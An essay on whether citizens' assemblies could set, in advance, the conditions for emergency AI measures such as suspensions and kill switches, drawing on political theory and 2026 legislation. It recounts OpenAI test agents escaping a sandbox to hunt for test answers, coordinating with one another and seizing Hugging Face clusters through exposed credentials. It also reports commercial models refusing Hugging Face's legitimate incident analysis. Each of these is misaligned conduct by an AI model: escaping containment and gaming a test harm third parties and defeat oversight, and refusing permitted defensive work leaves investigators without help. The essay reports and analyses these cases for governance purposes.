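# Asking the public in advance when emergency AI measures would be justified

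## What it means to ask the public in advance about AI emergencies

Advance public consultation on AI emergencies means asking ordinary people, before anything has gone wrong, when a government or company would be justified in suspending an AI model, closing a data centre or halting the training of a new system. It is still largely a proposal, and the argument for it starts with timing. A dangerous incident may call for action within hours, while a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people hear evidence and work out recommendations together, takes weeks or months. DemNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* reports that over 1,000 such assemblies and related forums have been held worldwide, and describes them as slow, resource-intensive and hard to scale.

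Slow public deliberation is not always a problem. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether Harvard could build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one species into another. The city convened a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, who held hearings for months and then wrote safeguards much like those that scientists had already recommended. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) offers the episode as a model for AI. But the city could wait for the board's answer because Harvard had not yet built the laboratory, whereas there would be no time for months of hearings if an AI system were already doing damage.

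### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out many steps without a person directing each one.) The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and disabled some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

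According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents exploited a flaw in an internal software package server and reached the public internet on 8 July. They were looking for the answers to the test. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. By 12 July, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had administrator-level or comparable access to several of Hugging Face's computer clusters.

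Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own tools and made it public on 16 July, when it did not yet know whose model was behind the attack (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI found out only after an alert on its own network on 19 July. The next day it connected the alert to the break-in and blocked the test from running, and on 21 July it announced that its models were responsible (OpenAI, 2026). On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

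No assembly could have met between 8 and 12 July, or in the day between the alert and the first containment steps. But the argument from speed fits the weeks before the break-in less well. In late May a team inside OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI made repairs after a server outage on 4 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

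So there was time to act in June. Staff saw the evidence but judged that it did not call for a stop, and the leaders who handled the outage did not understand that the agents were communicating. A rule written beforehand, stating which findings are enough to halt a test, might have helped. The incident is weak evidence on whether the public should help write such a rule, because OpenAI was halting an internal prototype that no customer used. Public consent matters much more when an official orders the suspension of a system that hospitals or businesses rely on, over its owner's objections.

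The incident also shows why the public might want limits on such orders. Hugging Face used language models to detect the attack and then to analyze more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to a downloadable model running on its own machines. An order to shut down all AI services could have left the defenders without their tools during the attack.

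### The basic terms

An *emergency AI measure* is a fast, coercive step against a serious AI danger, such as suspending a model, closing a data centre or halting training. Suppose a rule required a test to stop if the agents being tested reached the public internet without permission, and to resume only once an outside reviewer had cleared it. Stopping the test is the measure, and the unauthorised access is the *trigger condition*, the stated event or finding that makes a given measure permissible or required. The *certifier* is the person or body that declares that the condition has been met. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had to make the equivalent judgement.

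Asking people when a measure would be permissible is different from asking when it would be required. If a trigger only permits a measure, officials may decline to act when acting looks unwise. Requiring the measure removes that discretion. This protects against officials who dither or bow to a company's pressure, but it also leads to some shutdowns that nobody handling the emergency would have chosen.

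A *public mandate registered in advance* is a dated, published statement, based on public deliberation, of which measures are justified, under which trigger conditions and within which limits. Limits might include how long a suspension can last before someone must renew it. Because the statement is on record, anyone can check afterwards whether officials kept to what people had endorsed or claimed public backing that nobody had given. The mandate gives nobody a legal power on its own. Legislators have proposed bills on shutting AI systems down, and a mandate could shape such a bill or guide the officials who apply it.

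A *mini-public* would do the deliberating. This is a group of ordinary people, drawn by lot to resemble the population, who learn about an issue and discuss it before reaching a judgement. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a mini-public usually has tens or hundreds of members. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several days or weekends and writes recommendations. Organisers can also run a *scenario-based consultation*, in which people judge what should be done in hypothetical situations, which suits emergencies that have not happened yet. All of these methods leave open the question of *carry-over*, meaning how far judgements made before a crisis still hold, and are still used, during it.

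### How deliberation differs from a poll or a referendum

Pollsters already ask people about the speed of AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, so the 22-point gap is not evidence that opinion changed. A politician can still learn from these majorities that voters are uneasy. But they don't help an official who must decide tonight whether a particular finding justifies closing a particular data centre, because respondents were answering a much vaguer question with whatever they knew at the time. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, similarly treats polling as a source of broad indicators only.

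A better poll could ask the specific question, but most respondents would be considering it for the first time and would have only a few seconds to weigh a technical risk against the harms of a shutdown. Deliberation gives them briefings, experts to question and other people's objections to answer. A *deliberative poll* combines the two methods. Researchers survey a random sample, brief its members and let them discuss the issue, then survey them again to measure how their opinions changed.

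Every eligible voter may take part in a referendum, and the result carries an authority that a sample of a few hundred people cannot match. But a referendum is a poor way to write an emergency mandate. Such a mandate must specify which events permit which measures, for how long, and with what exceptions, while a ballot usually lets voters only accept or reject wording that someone else has fixed. Voters could more plausibly ratify a mandate that a mini-public had already worked out.

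The mini-public has the opposite weakness. Nobody elected its members, and the rest of the population has not attended the briefings. At best, its conclusions show what the public would think given time and information, not that the public has agreed to them.

### Which proposals of 2026 concern emergencies

In 2026, several writers proposed giving randomly chosen citizens a role in AI governance, but most of these proposals were not about emergencies. The clearest exception is a short blog post, *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026), published on 5 August, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. It separates four tasks that people often treat as one.

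The first task is to state a society's values, meaning what it cares about and how much risk it will bear in pursuing it. Xiyue thinks assemblies are exceptionally well suited to this task because it calls for moral judgement and can be done slowly. Xiyue gives the example of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, for which the government convened 150 randomly selected people in 2019 to work out socially just ways of cutting carbon emissions.

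The second task is diagnosing a technical incident. Xiyue would keep assemblies out of this because the work is urgent and needs specialists, and because sharing the details with a large group could spread dangerous information. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wanted them to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, which nobody could expect of a panel drawn by lot.

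The third task, choosing an emergency response, is the hardest because officials must act quickly but, to be democratically legitimate, must also stay within bounds that the public has had some chance to set. Xiyue proposes that an assembly help establish those bounds beforehand, so that officials can respond quickly within them. The fourth task is to review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue considers assemblies well suited to this too, since their members can compare what was done with the norms set earlier.

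This is only an early outline of a public mandate registered in advance. Xiyue names no trigger conditions or certifier and does not explain how the bounds would bind anyone. The French convention is also a loose precedent, since its members were planning for a long-term emissions target rather than a sudden event. A deeper difficulty is that the first two tasks are hard to separate. "Stop a model when it becomes seriously dangerous" expresses a value but leaves the whole decision to whoever interprets "seriously". "Stop a test when agents reach the internet without permission" is far easier to apply, but writing it requires a good deal of knowledge about how AI tests fail. Citizens will therefore need technical help before the crisis to set useful bounds, even if they stay out of the diagnosis during it.

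Frazier's other 2026 proposal, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, would have a randomly selected council of 100 people choose three "constitutions", the documents in which AI companies set out the values their models should follow. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. Members would serve for two years, starting with three months of briefings. Once trained, a standing council like this could presumably meet at shorter notice than an assembly recruited from scratch, though Frazier does not propose it for that purpose or for decisions about shutdowns.

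The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, write mainly about the general direction and pace of AI. They have favoured random selection for some time, and made the case for it in Fortune (2023). Landemore's plan for a global public consultation, set out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, concerns who should decide what AI is for. In a Japanese television interview in September, transcribed in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. She argued that safe kinds such as translation should keep accelerating, and that computing power should go to safe kinds instead of the least understood ones.

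Landemore and Tang's joint essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), appeared two days later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for slower development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed. The essay explains why agreement among executives is not enough. Each company fears that its rivals will race ahead, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other. Landemore and Tang compare both contests to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal.

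Suppose a shared slowdown is worth S to each company if all the others hold to it and nothing if one breaks away, while racing is worth a smaller but certain amount H. If p is the probability that all the others hold, slowing down has an expected value of p × S, so a company does better by slowing down whenever p is greater than H/S. Nobody has to force the companies to slow down if they have good enough grounds for trusting one another. To provide those grounds, Landemore and Tang ask for verification and a witness whom all parties find credible. Outside evaluators with access to the companies' systems could supply some of the verification, but evaluators whom the companies engage, and who judge by risk thresholds that the companies define, will not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent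 of both the companies and national governments.

The argument depends on the players believing that S is larger than H. Hendrix quotes President Trump, who told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believes this values the lead above any shared slowdown, so no witness, however credible, would change its choice.

Landemore and Tang describe a lasting arrangement among rivals, while an emergency measure is a single act against a particular danger, but their point about witnesses applies to both. If a company picks and pays the people who decide whether a trigger condition has been met, the public has reason to doubt them when they find no emergency, just as it has reason to doubt an official who finds one at a politically convenient moment.

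## Can consent given in advance justify emergency action?

An official who suspends a model or closes a data centre will want to show that the public accepts such steps, although nobody had time to ask. A mandate from a mini-public can show this only if five premises hold:

1. Coercive measures need public justification.
2. In an emergency there is no time to obtain it.
3. Conditions on which people deliberated earlier can supply it.
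4. A mini-public can speak for the wider public in setting those conditions.
5. The emergency that arrives is of a kind that the mini-public considered.

The demand for public justification comes from deliberative democracy, a school of political theory that traces the authority of laws to reasoning among citizens. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017) that citizens owe one another reasons that everyone can reasonably accept for the coercive policies they must obey. Even a correct policy can fail this test. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that scientists may ignore a long-refuted view to reach an answer sooner, but a majority must answer the people it is about to coerce, however wrong it thinks they are.

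Firefighters can break down doors without first justifying themselves to anyone because lawmakers publicly gave them that power long before the fire. Few people would accept the same conduct from someone without that authority, so the example supports the idea of an advance mandate. The argument matters much less when a company halts its own training run, because the company is then acting on its own property.

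### Permitting, requiring and limiting

A mandate can permit a measure, require it, or only set limits, leaving officials to choose measures under the powers they already hold. Such limits could prohibit suspensions from lasting more than three days without renewal, or prohibit orders that cut off hospitals. These three kinds of mandate depend on the five premises to different degrees.

| Premise | Permitting | Requiring | Limiting |
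|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion needs public justification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| There is no time to obtain it | Yes | Not always | No |
| Earlier deliberation can supply it | Yes | Yes, and it must outrank officials' judgement on the day | Only for ruling things out |
| A mini-public can speak for the public | Yes | Yes | In a weaker form |
| The mini-public considered this kind of emergency | Yes | Yes, including how the measure could backfire | Not for general limits |

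Permission given in advance is useful mainly when officials have no time to consult the public. If they could do so this week, they would have little use for what an assembly concluded last year. Requirements and limits set in advance can be useful even when there is time, because people under pressure may still judge badly.

A requirement is the hardest to defend, because the people who set it have to claim that their earlier judgement should prevail over that of officials who can see what is happening. A limit such as an expiry date is easier to defend because it makes sense in almost any emergency, including one nobody foresaw. It also takes discretion away from officials, so a mini-public that sets it only needs to reflect the public's wishes better than officials would on their own.

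But an official who respects a limit still needs a law or some other authority for the measure itself. Limits can also do harm. A three-day cap on a shutdown protects the company's customers, but the model may injure people once it is running again.

### How much time an emergency leaves

Elaine Scarry, a social theorist at Harvard, thinks governments are far too quick to claim that they lack time. In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2012), she argues that clear thinking and rapid action are compatible. She told David Johnson of *Boston Review* in an interview that people can deliberate in advance, build the results into laws and protocols, and then act very quickly. Someone who has prepared may have to improvise one step out of ten, but has already rehearsed the rest.

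One of her examples comes close to an advance mandate. In a 2003 referendum, Swiss voters kept a law that obliges every citizen either to build a fallout shelter at home or to pay for a place in a public one. They accepted this burden themselves, before any attack. An AI mandate from a mini-public would resemble the Swiss law only in being made before an emergency, because at most a few hundred people would write it and much of the burden would fall on companies and their customers.

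Another of Scarry's examples is less encouraging. The United States Constitution allows only Congress to declare war, which forces the country to deliberate before it fights. Scarry argues that presidents have evaded this requirement since the invention of nuclear weapons. If she is right, the need to act quickly has overridden even a constitutional rule, and a registered mandate would have far less legal weight.

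Her scepticism about urgency also narrows what advance consent is needed to justify. A legislature cannot act in time to order a system cut off tonight, but it can decide whether to keep the system cut off for three months. The argument for relying on advance permission is therefore strongest in the first hours and days, and weakens as courts, lawmakers or a recalled assembly become able to judge the actual case.

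### Binding oneself and binding others

The usual example of a decision that binds the future is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without going to them. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the social theorist Jon Elster notes that many writers have seen constitutions in this way, as a people's protection against its own predictable tendency to decide unwisely. In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003), Elster describes the traditional claim that people bind themselves by making a calm decision now to prevent impassioned ones later.

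Elster himself came to doubt that constitutions are acts of self-binding. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, he quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster finds this too strong, but closer to the truth than the idea that peoples write constitutions mainly to restrain themselves. He adds that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

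An AI mandate is more like the wax Ulysses put in his crew's ears than the rope that tied him to the mast, because it mainly restricts other people. The assembly's members would bind officials and companies, and would burden everyone who relies on a suspended system, while giving up little themselves. The mandate can still be legitimate, since most laws bind people who did not write them. But its defenders cannot justify it by appealing to Ulysses's authority over his own body. They have to show that the people who bear the burdens had good reason to accept them.

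Advance consent also raises the question of why a past decision should govern the present. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how the consent of the governed can be reconciled with a founding convention that pre-empts later consent. This worry is serious for a constitution that a minority can shield from amendment, but milder for a dated mandate that the public can revoke or replace.

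Being able to withdraw consent isn't enough on its own. Lafont takes the political theorist Jane Mansbridge to hold that citizens do not defer blindly if they authorise an institution and can withdraw that authority. Lafont replies that people who authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy just because they can change their minds later. By the same reasoning, a mandate that let officials do "whatever is necessary" would justify very little, however many people approved it. People have to consent to the particular measure and to the circumstances in which officials may use it.

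Even specific consent loses force if new facts emerge during the crisis. Citizens who agreed to the closure of a data centre without knowing that ambulances depended on it would have good reason to reconsider. But preferences can also shift under threat partly because of panic, and that is a reason to hold people to what they decided when they were calm.

### Against writing the exception down

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and prominent thinker of the Third Reich, argued that nobody can set the rules for an emergency in advance. According to Current Affairs' *The Politics of Emergencies* (2020), he held that sovereignty is the power to declare an emergency and that no norms or procedures can govern one. In Oren Gross's reconstruction (*Chaos and Rules*, 2003), Schmitt reasoned that legal rules presuppose a normal situation, which an extreme case destroys. Such cases vary endlessly, so nobody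 can anticipate them all, and no general rule made beforehand can regulate them.

People can prepare for some emergencies even though nobody can list them all. For example, AI agents breaking out of a test is now a known kind of event, and a mini-public can consider what should happen the next time. The mandate won't cover an unlisted emergency, but that gap doesn't weaken its other provisions.

Schmitt's point about who decides is harder to answer. However carefully an assembly words a trigger condition, somebody has to declare that events have met it. If the wording is vague, whoever declares this has much of the power that Schmitt ascribed to the sovereign.

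Gross accepts that extreme cases occur but rejects Schmitt's conclusion that no norm applies to them. He limits his argument to violent crises such as war and terrorism, excluding economic crises and natural disasters, so applying it to AI extends it. He wants to keep emergency powers out of the law because governments under serious threat do what they think necessary whatever the constitution says, and because powers that a legislature creates for one emergency tend to outlast it. He therefore proposes to leave prohibitions intact and let officials break them in extreme cases, provided they openly admit what they did. The public then decides whether to ratify the act or punish it.

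One of his precedents is from 1861, when President Lincoln told Congress that he had taken wartime measures "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to ratify them. Congress ratified his military measures that August. Thomas Jefferson had earlier compared an official in this position to a guardian who makes an unauthorised bargain for a child's benefit. When the child grows up, the guardian must explain himself, and the child may reject the bargain.

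That risk is essential to the proposal. Gross thinks that officials who cannot be sure of approval will hesitate to break the law without a compelling reason. A permitting mandate removes some of that restraint, because the official can point to approval already on record. This is a good reason to be wary of registering broad permissions, but not of registering limits, which give no official advance approval.

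It is doubtful that the uncertainty restrains officials much in practice. Gross concedes that when people sue federal officials personally for violating their constitutional rights, the government will almost certainly pay. He also observes that executives usually have strong public support in emergencies, which makes ratification likely just when scrutiny matters most. Fear of punishment can also deter justified shutdowns as well as unjustified ones, and the failure at OpenAI in June 2026 was a failure to act.

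Gross expects officials to feel most uneasy about breaking the law where the constitution is old and cherished. This poses a further difficulty for AI, because the law on shutting down AI systems is too new to inspire much reverence, and in places there may be no clear rule to break. A registered mandate could provide a clear standard while still requiring officials to answer for their actions afterwards, as Gross demands. An official who invoked it would have to show that events had met the trigger condition and that the order stayed within the mandate's limits.

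### Whether a mini-public can speak for everyone else

Lafont objects to giving mini-publics the power to decide for people who did not take part. Mini-publics attract reformers because they seem to be both a mirror of the population and a filter that replaces hasty opinions with considered ones. Lafont argues that they cannot claim both kinds of authority at once. Members start out thinking much as the public does, but the briefings are meant to change their views and often do, after which the members no longer mirror a public that attended no briefings.

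If defenders appeal to the quality of the members' judgement, Lafont asks why the assembly should mirror the public at all, since experts might judge better, and so might a group that included foreigners or excluded biased citizens. If defenders appeal instead to the members' resemblance to the public, they have to explain why everyone should trust the majority. Suppose that, after hearing the same witnesses, 60% of an assembly would permit closing a data centre on given evidence and 40% would not. A citizen at home has no particular reason to think she would have sided with the 60%, so if she accepts their verdict merely because they are the majority, she is deferring blindly in Lafont's sense.

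Landemore and other defenders of assemblies chosen by lot argue that these assemblies are more equal because everyone has the same chance of selection, whereas few people have a realistic chance of winning an election. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a response to Lafont's book *Democracy Without Shortcuts*, disputes that the public would be unaware of what such an assembly was doing. It lists four ways for citizens to see or influence what a randomly chosen chamber does, beginning with an elected house that examines its proposals in public. Equal chances show that nobody rigged the selection, but they don't give the losing minority a reason to accept the result. An elected house helps more because it gives people outside the chamber another opportunity to object.

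In a survey by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, people were more willing to accept an assembly's decision if they saw its members as like them, even after the researchers controlled for whether they liked the decision. Lafont replies that "like me" could mean only that the members were ordinary citizens and not politicians. She also argues that surveys can establish only that people feel deference is legitimate, not that it is.

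Lafont's own work suggests a better reply, which is that the public can debate a mandate before anyone uses it. She approves of what she calls anticipatory uses of mini-publics, on matters such as gene editing where most people have not yet formed an opinion. The members work out what is at stake and bring it to public attention, and citizens then argue about it. An emergency mandate leaves time for this, because months or years may pass before anyone invokes it. Before then, companies, parties and newspapers can attack it, and a legislature can amend or adopt it. But if hardly anyone hears of the mandate, the lack of objections doesn't show that people agree with it.

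Public attention also makes a mandate harder to override. The philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a country whose mild sentencing works well until an offender who was spared prison commits a horrific crime, and politicians exploit the outrage. He would put sentencing under a commission that includes ordinary citizens. Lafont answers that politicians could hardly exploit outrage to bring back the death penalty in Europe, because most Europeans have a settled view against it. A commission that bypasses the public leaves people as easy to manipulate as before. Similarly, a mandate understood only by the people who drafted it would do little to stop a minister from exploiting a frightening AI incident.

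In an actual emergency, the alternative to a mini-public's judgement is more often that of a few officials than that of the whole citizenry. Lafont allows that a mini-public might share power with institutions that, like courts, do not depend on direct ratification by citizens, without making the system less democratic. A mini-public that sets limits on officials fits that description better than one that orders them to act.

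### People abroad

Suppose the United States suspended a model that clinics in other countries depend on. Patients at those clinics were not in the lottery for the American assembly, so nothing its members decided in advance counts as the patients' consent. The patients also would have had no say if American officials had left a dangerous model running.

Lafont distinguishes two principles. Under the all-affected principle, justice requires people to rightfully regulate their dealings with everyone they cannot avoid affecting. Under the all-subjected principle, democracy requires people subject to a regulation to be able to see themselves as its authors. A national mandate could therefore have democratic authority over national officials and still treat patients abroad unjustly. Limits that protected those patients, such as advance notice or an exemption for medical uses, would reduce the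 injustice even though the patients had no vote.

A national assembly could also reserve seats for foreigners. According to Lafont, foreign members might improve a mini-public's judgement but would make it unrepresentative of the citizenry. For a measure with worldwide effects, though, the citizens of one country are arguably the wrong group to represent. Landemore and Tang propose an assembly that would represent all of humanity. But no government answers to such a body, and Lafont's objection would apply to it more strongly because its members would speak for billions of people who had heard none of the evidence.

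### When the trigger and the danger come apart

A mandate might require officials to suspend any model whose agents break into another organisation's systems. If a model did this while several hospitals were using it to fend off a separate cyberattack, officials would have to suspend it even if they judged that this would do more harm than good. If the mandate only permitted suspension, they could decline and explain why. A mandate that only limited their powers would not oblige them to act either.

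Ulysses' crew had a similar problem. In his essay *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the order or the one who now begs them to untie him. In Homer's telling, Ulysses had warned them that he would beg and had told them to tighten the ropes when he did, so they could recognise the plea as one he had told them to ignore. If he had signalled instead that the ship was about to hit a rock, they could not have relied on his earlier order to decide what to do.

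Officials can apply the same test. If the assembly heard that a suspension would cost a company money and inconvenience its customers, and required it anyway, officials can't refuse for those reasons. If nobody raised the danger to hospitals, the members never judged this case. Officials might then exempt the hospitals from the suspension or, if that is impossible, decline to act, publish their reasons and face judgement afterwards, as Gross would ask of an official who broke a prohibition. The test requires a record of what the assembly considered. Officials could also abuse it, since they can nearly always find some detail that nobody discussed. An omitted detail should therefore count only if it would plausibly have changed the members' minds, and someone other than the officials should decide whether it meets that standard.

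Suppose the mandate permits suspension only when agents reach the internet without authorisation. Investigators discover that a model with no internet connection has been planting hidden flaws in code that engineers then install elsewhere. This does not meet the trigger condition, but the danger looks real.

Much depends on why the mandate does not cover the case. If the assembly considered suspension on such evidence and rejected it, officials who act are overriding a public judgement. If the possibility never came up, they are not overriding a judgement, but they cannot claim public approval. Officials may still have other legal powers. If they have none, they face the choice Gross describes, between obeying the law and breaking it openly in the hope of ratification.

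Officials who act outside the mandate would still have to obey the limits that apply to every emergency measure. They could order a short suspension, disclose the evidence and ask a legislature to ratify the order, while an assembly of the kind Xiyue proposes for reviewing institutions' conduct considered whether to add a new trigger condition. But any official can claim that a danger looks real, including one who wants to silence a critic or help a favoured company, so acting outside the mandate should be riskier for officials than following it. An official who follows the mandate has to prove that a stated event occurred, while one who goes beyond it has to persuade the public that the danger justified the order and should be held personally accountable if the public is not persuaded.

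## Choosing the measures and defining what would trigger them

Organisers will get more useful answers from an assembly if they name a measure and an event, and say how strong the evidence is, how long the measure would last and who would lose by it. A general question such as "When would drastic action against an AI system be justified?" invites an answer as vague as "when it becomes dangerous". They might instead ask: "AI agents have entered another company's computers without permission but have hurt nobody so far. May the government suspend the model for three days if 200 clinics would have to go back to paper records?" People will still disagree, but they will all be considering the same case.

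### What legislators have proposed

The most detailed bill on emergency AI measures so far is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the term ended in January.

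The draft bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Its triggers match those that Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described on the day of introduction, so the sponsors had apparently settled on them before they knew of the incident. This weighs against the concern, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the incident.

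In Britain, attempts to create a shutdown power have taken the form of amendments to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed one in May, and UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) gives the full text. The clause would allow regulations giving a minister the power to shut down data centres, or the AI systems they run, in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the campaign group Control AI backed the clause but the government had not endorsed it. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that it was listed for debate in the Commons on 16 June.

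By September, peers in the House of Lords had called for emergency powers of this kind, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment that would let the state intervene if a model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government resisted, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

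On 19 October the government tabled its own clause. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for refusal. Those powers would help officials find out what a system can do or why an incident happened, but would not by themselves let officials stop it. The bill was still before Parliament on 24 November, when MPs voted 278 to 93 against a change to one of the Lords' amendments (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)*, 2026).

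The public seems to have had little part in setting the triggers. Neither the announcement of the American bill nor the explanatory statement for Sobel's clause mentions any public deliberation. The announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), cites a poll in which 86% of voters wanted developers to have a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. But voters can want that ability to exist without having a view on when it should be used. The British government plans to consult industry as it writes the detailed rules for its own clause, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

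### A ladder of measures

"Shut it down" can mean several things, and a person might accept one and reject another on the same evidence. The table lists five measures, starting with the mildest.

| Measure | Cost | Reversibility | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling a system, or disabling one of its capabilities | Slower or poorer service | Minutes or hours | Users of that system |
| Suspending one model | Users lose the service unless they have a backup | Fast, if the company keeps the model intact | All who use it through the company, at home and abroad |
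| Closing a data centre | Every service at the site stops, including harmless ones | Slower, since many systems must restart safely | The site's customers, though a dangerous model may keep running elsewhere |
| Halting a training run | Idle computers, a later product and perhaps a lost lead | Engineers can resume from a saved copy | One developer, leaving models already in use untouched |
| General moratorium | Everyone goes without the benefits of new systems | Easy to lift in law, but nobody regains the lost time | Every developer who complies |

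Ranking the measures by severity gives only a rough order. Halting a training run sounds more drastic than closing a data centre, but most people would not notice it, whereas a closure could cut off a bank that has nothing to do with the danger. An assembly might therefore permit a halt to training on weaker evidence. A company that expects to lose its lead over a rival would rank the two differently. This is a reason to tell participants who each measure would harm, as well as how much.

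Some useful measures fall between throttling and suspension. Under the American bill, Homeland Security would consider requiring companies to be able to switch any operation that depends on a dangerous system to a backup or an earlier version. This could make a suspension acceptable to people who would otherwise reject it because of the clinics. A company under an emergency order would also have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so that it could restore the system afterwards.

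An order may have no effect on the danger. Smith points out that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer and depends on American and Chinese models. Closing a data centre in Leeds would not stop a model in Virginia from answering British users. A company also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

An American order, by contrast, could affect people far beyond the United States, who did not elect the government that gave it. In July Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, according to a Reuters report cited by Politico. The White House had just abruptly restricted new model releases, and other governments were growing wary of Washington's control over models their own countries use.

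The current proposals focus on the first three measures. The American bill lists stopping a system from running, cutting off its users and shutting it down, but not halting the training of a new one. An assembly that thinks training poses the greatest danger would have to ask separately for the power to halt it.

### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger condition can be harm a system has already caused, behavior observed in the system, a capability it has, or an estimate of how likely it is to cause harm. Each strikes a different balance between acting early and acting on good evidence.

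A trigger can be defined by harm already done. Under the American bill, an order may follow if a system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. People can understand such a trigger without knowing how AI works. It also implies that one death is equivalent to $10 million in damage, which an assembly could debate directly. But investigators may need weeks to show that the system caused the deaths, and by then officials can prevent only further harm. This kind of trigger comes too late if the first accident could kill thousands.

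**Observed behaviour.** The same bill would allow an order, even if nobody has been hurt, when a system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down or hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring mechanism. This wording is difficult to apply because, although investigators can check logs to see whether a system switched off a monitor, there is no settled method for establishing what a system intends.

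The bill's "loss-of-control scenario" has the same problem, since it requires a system to pursue a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that OpenAI's system "was directed to do something, and then did it". On that description, the system pursued the intended goal, a good test result, by means nobody had authorised. A trigger that names the forbidden act, such as entering another organisation's computers, would not depend on the system's goal.

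Another obstacle to using the bill in a case like this one is that it excludes whatever happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast notes, the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and companies would look for it less keenly if finding it could bring a shutdown order. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test. Lawyers could argue that the agents left the test when they left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but it does not define "other structured testing". Legislators could remove the doubt by excluding only behaviour whose effects stay within the test environment.

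**Capability.** Officials can also act because of what a system could do. According to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. The office presents the bill as a response to this episode and the Hugging Face break-in. But under the bill's text, having a capability isn't enough to trigger an order, though hiding one can be, so it isn't clear that either episode would have allowed the Secretary to act.

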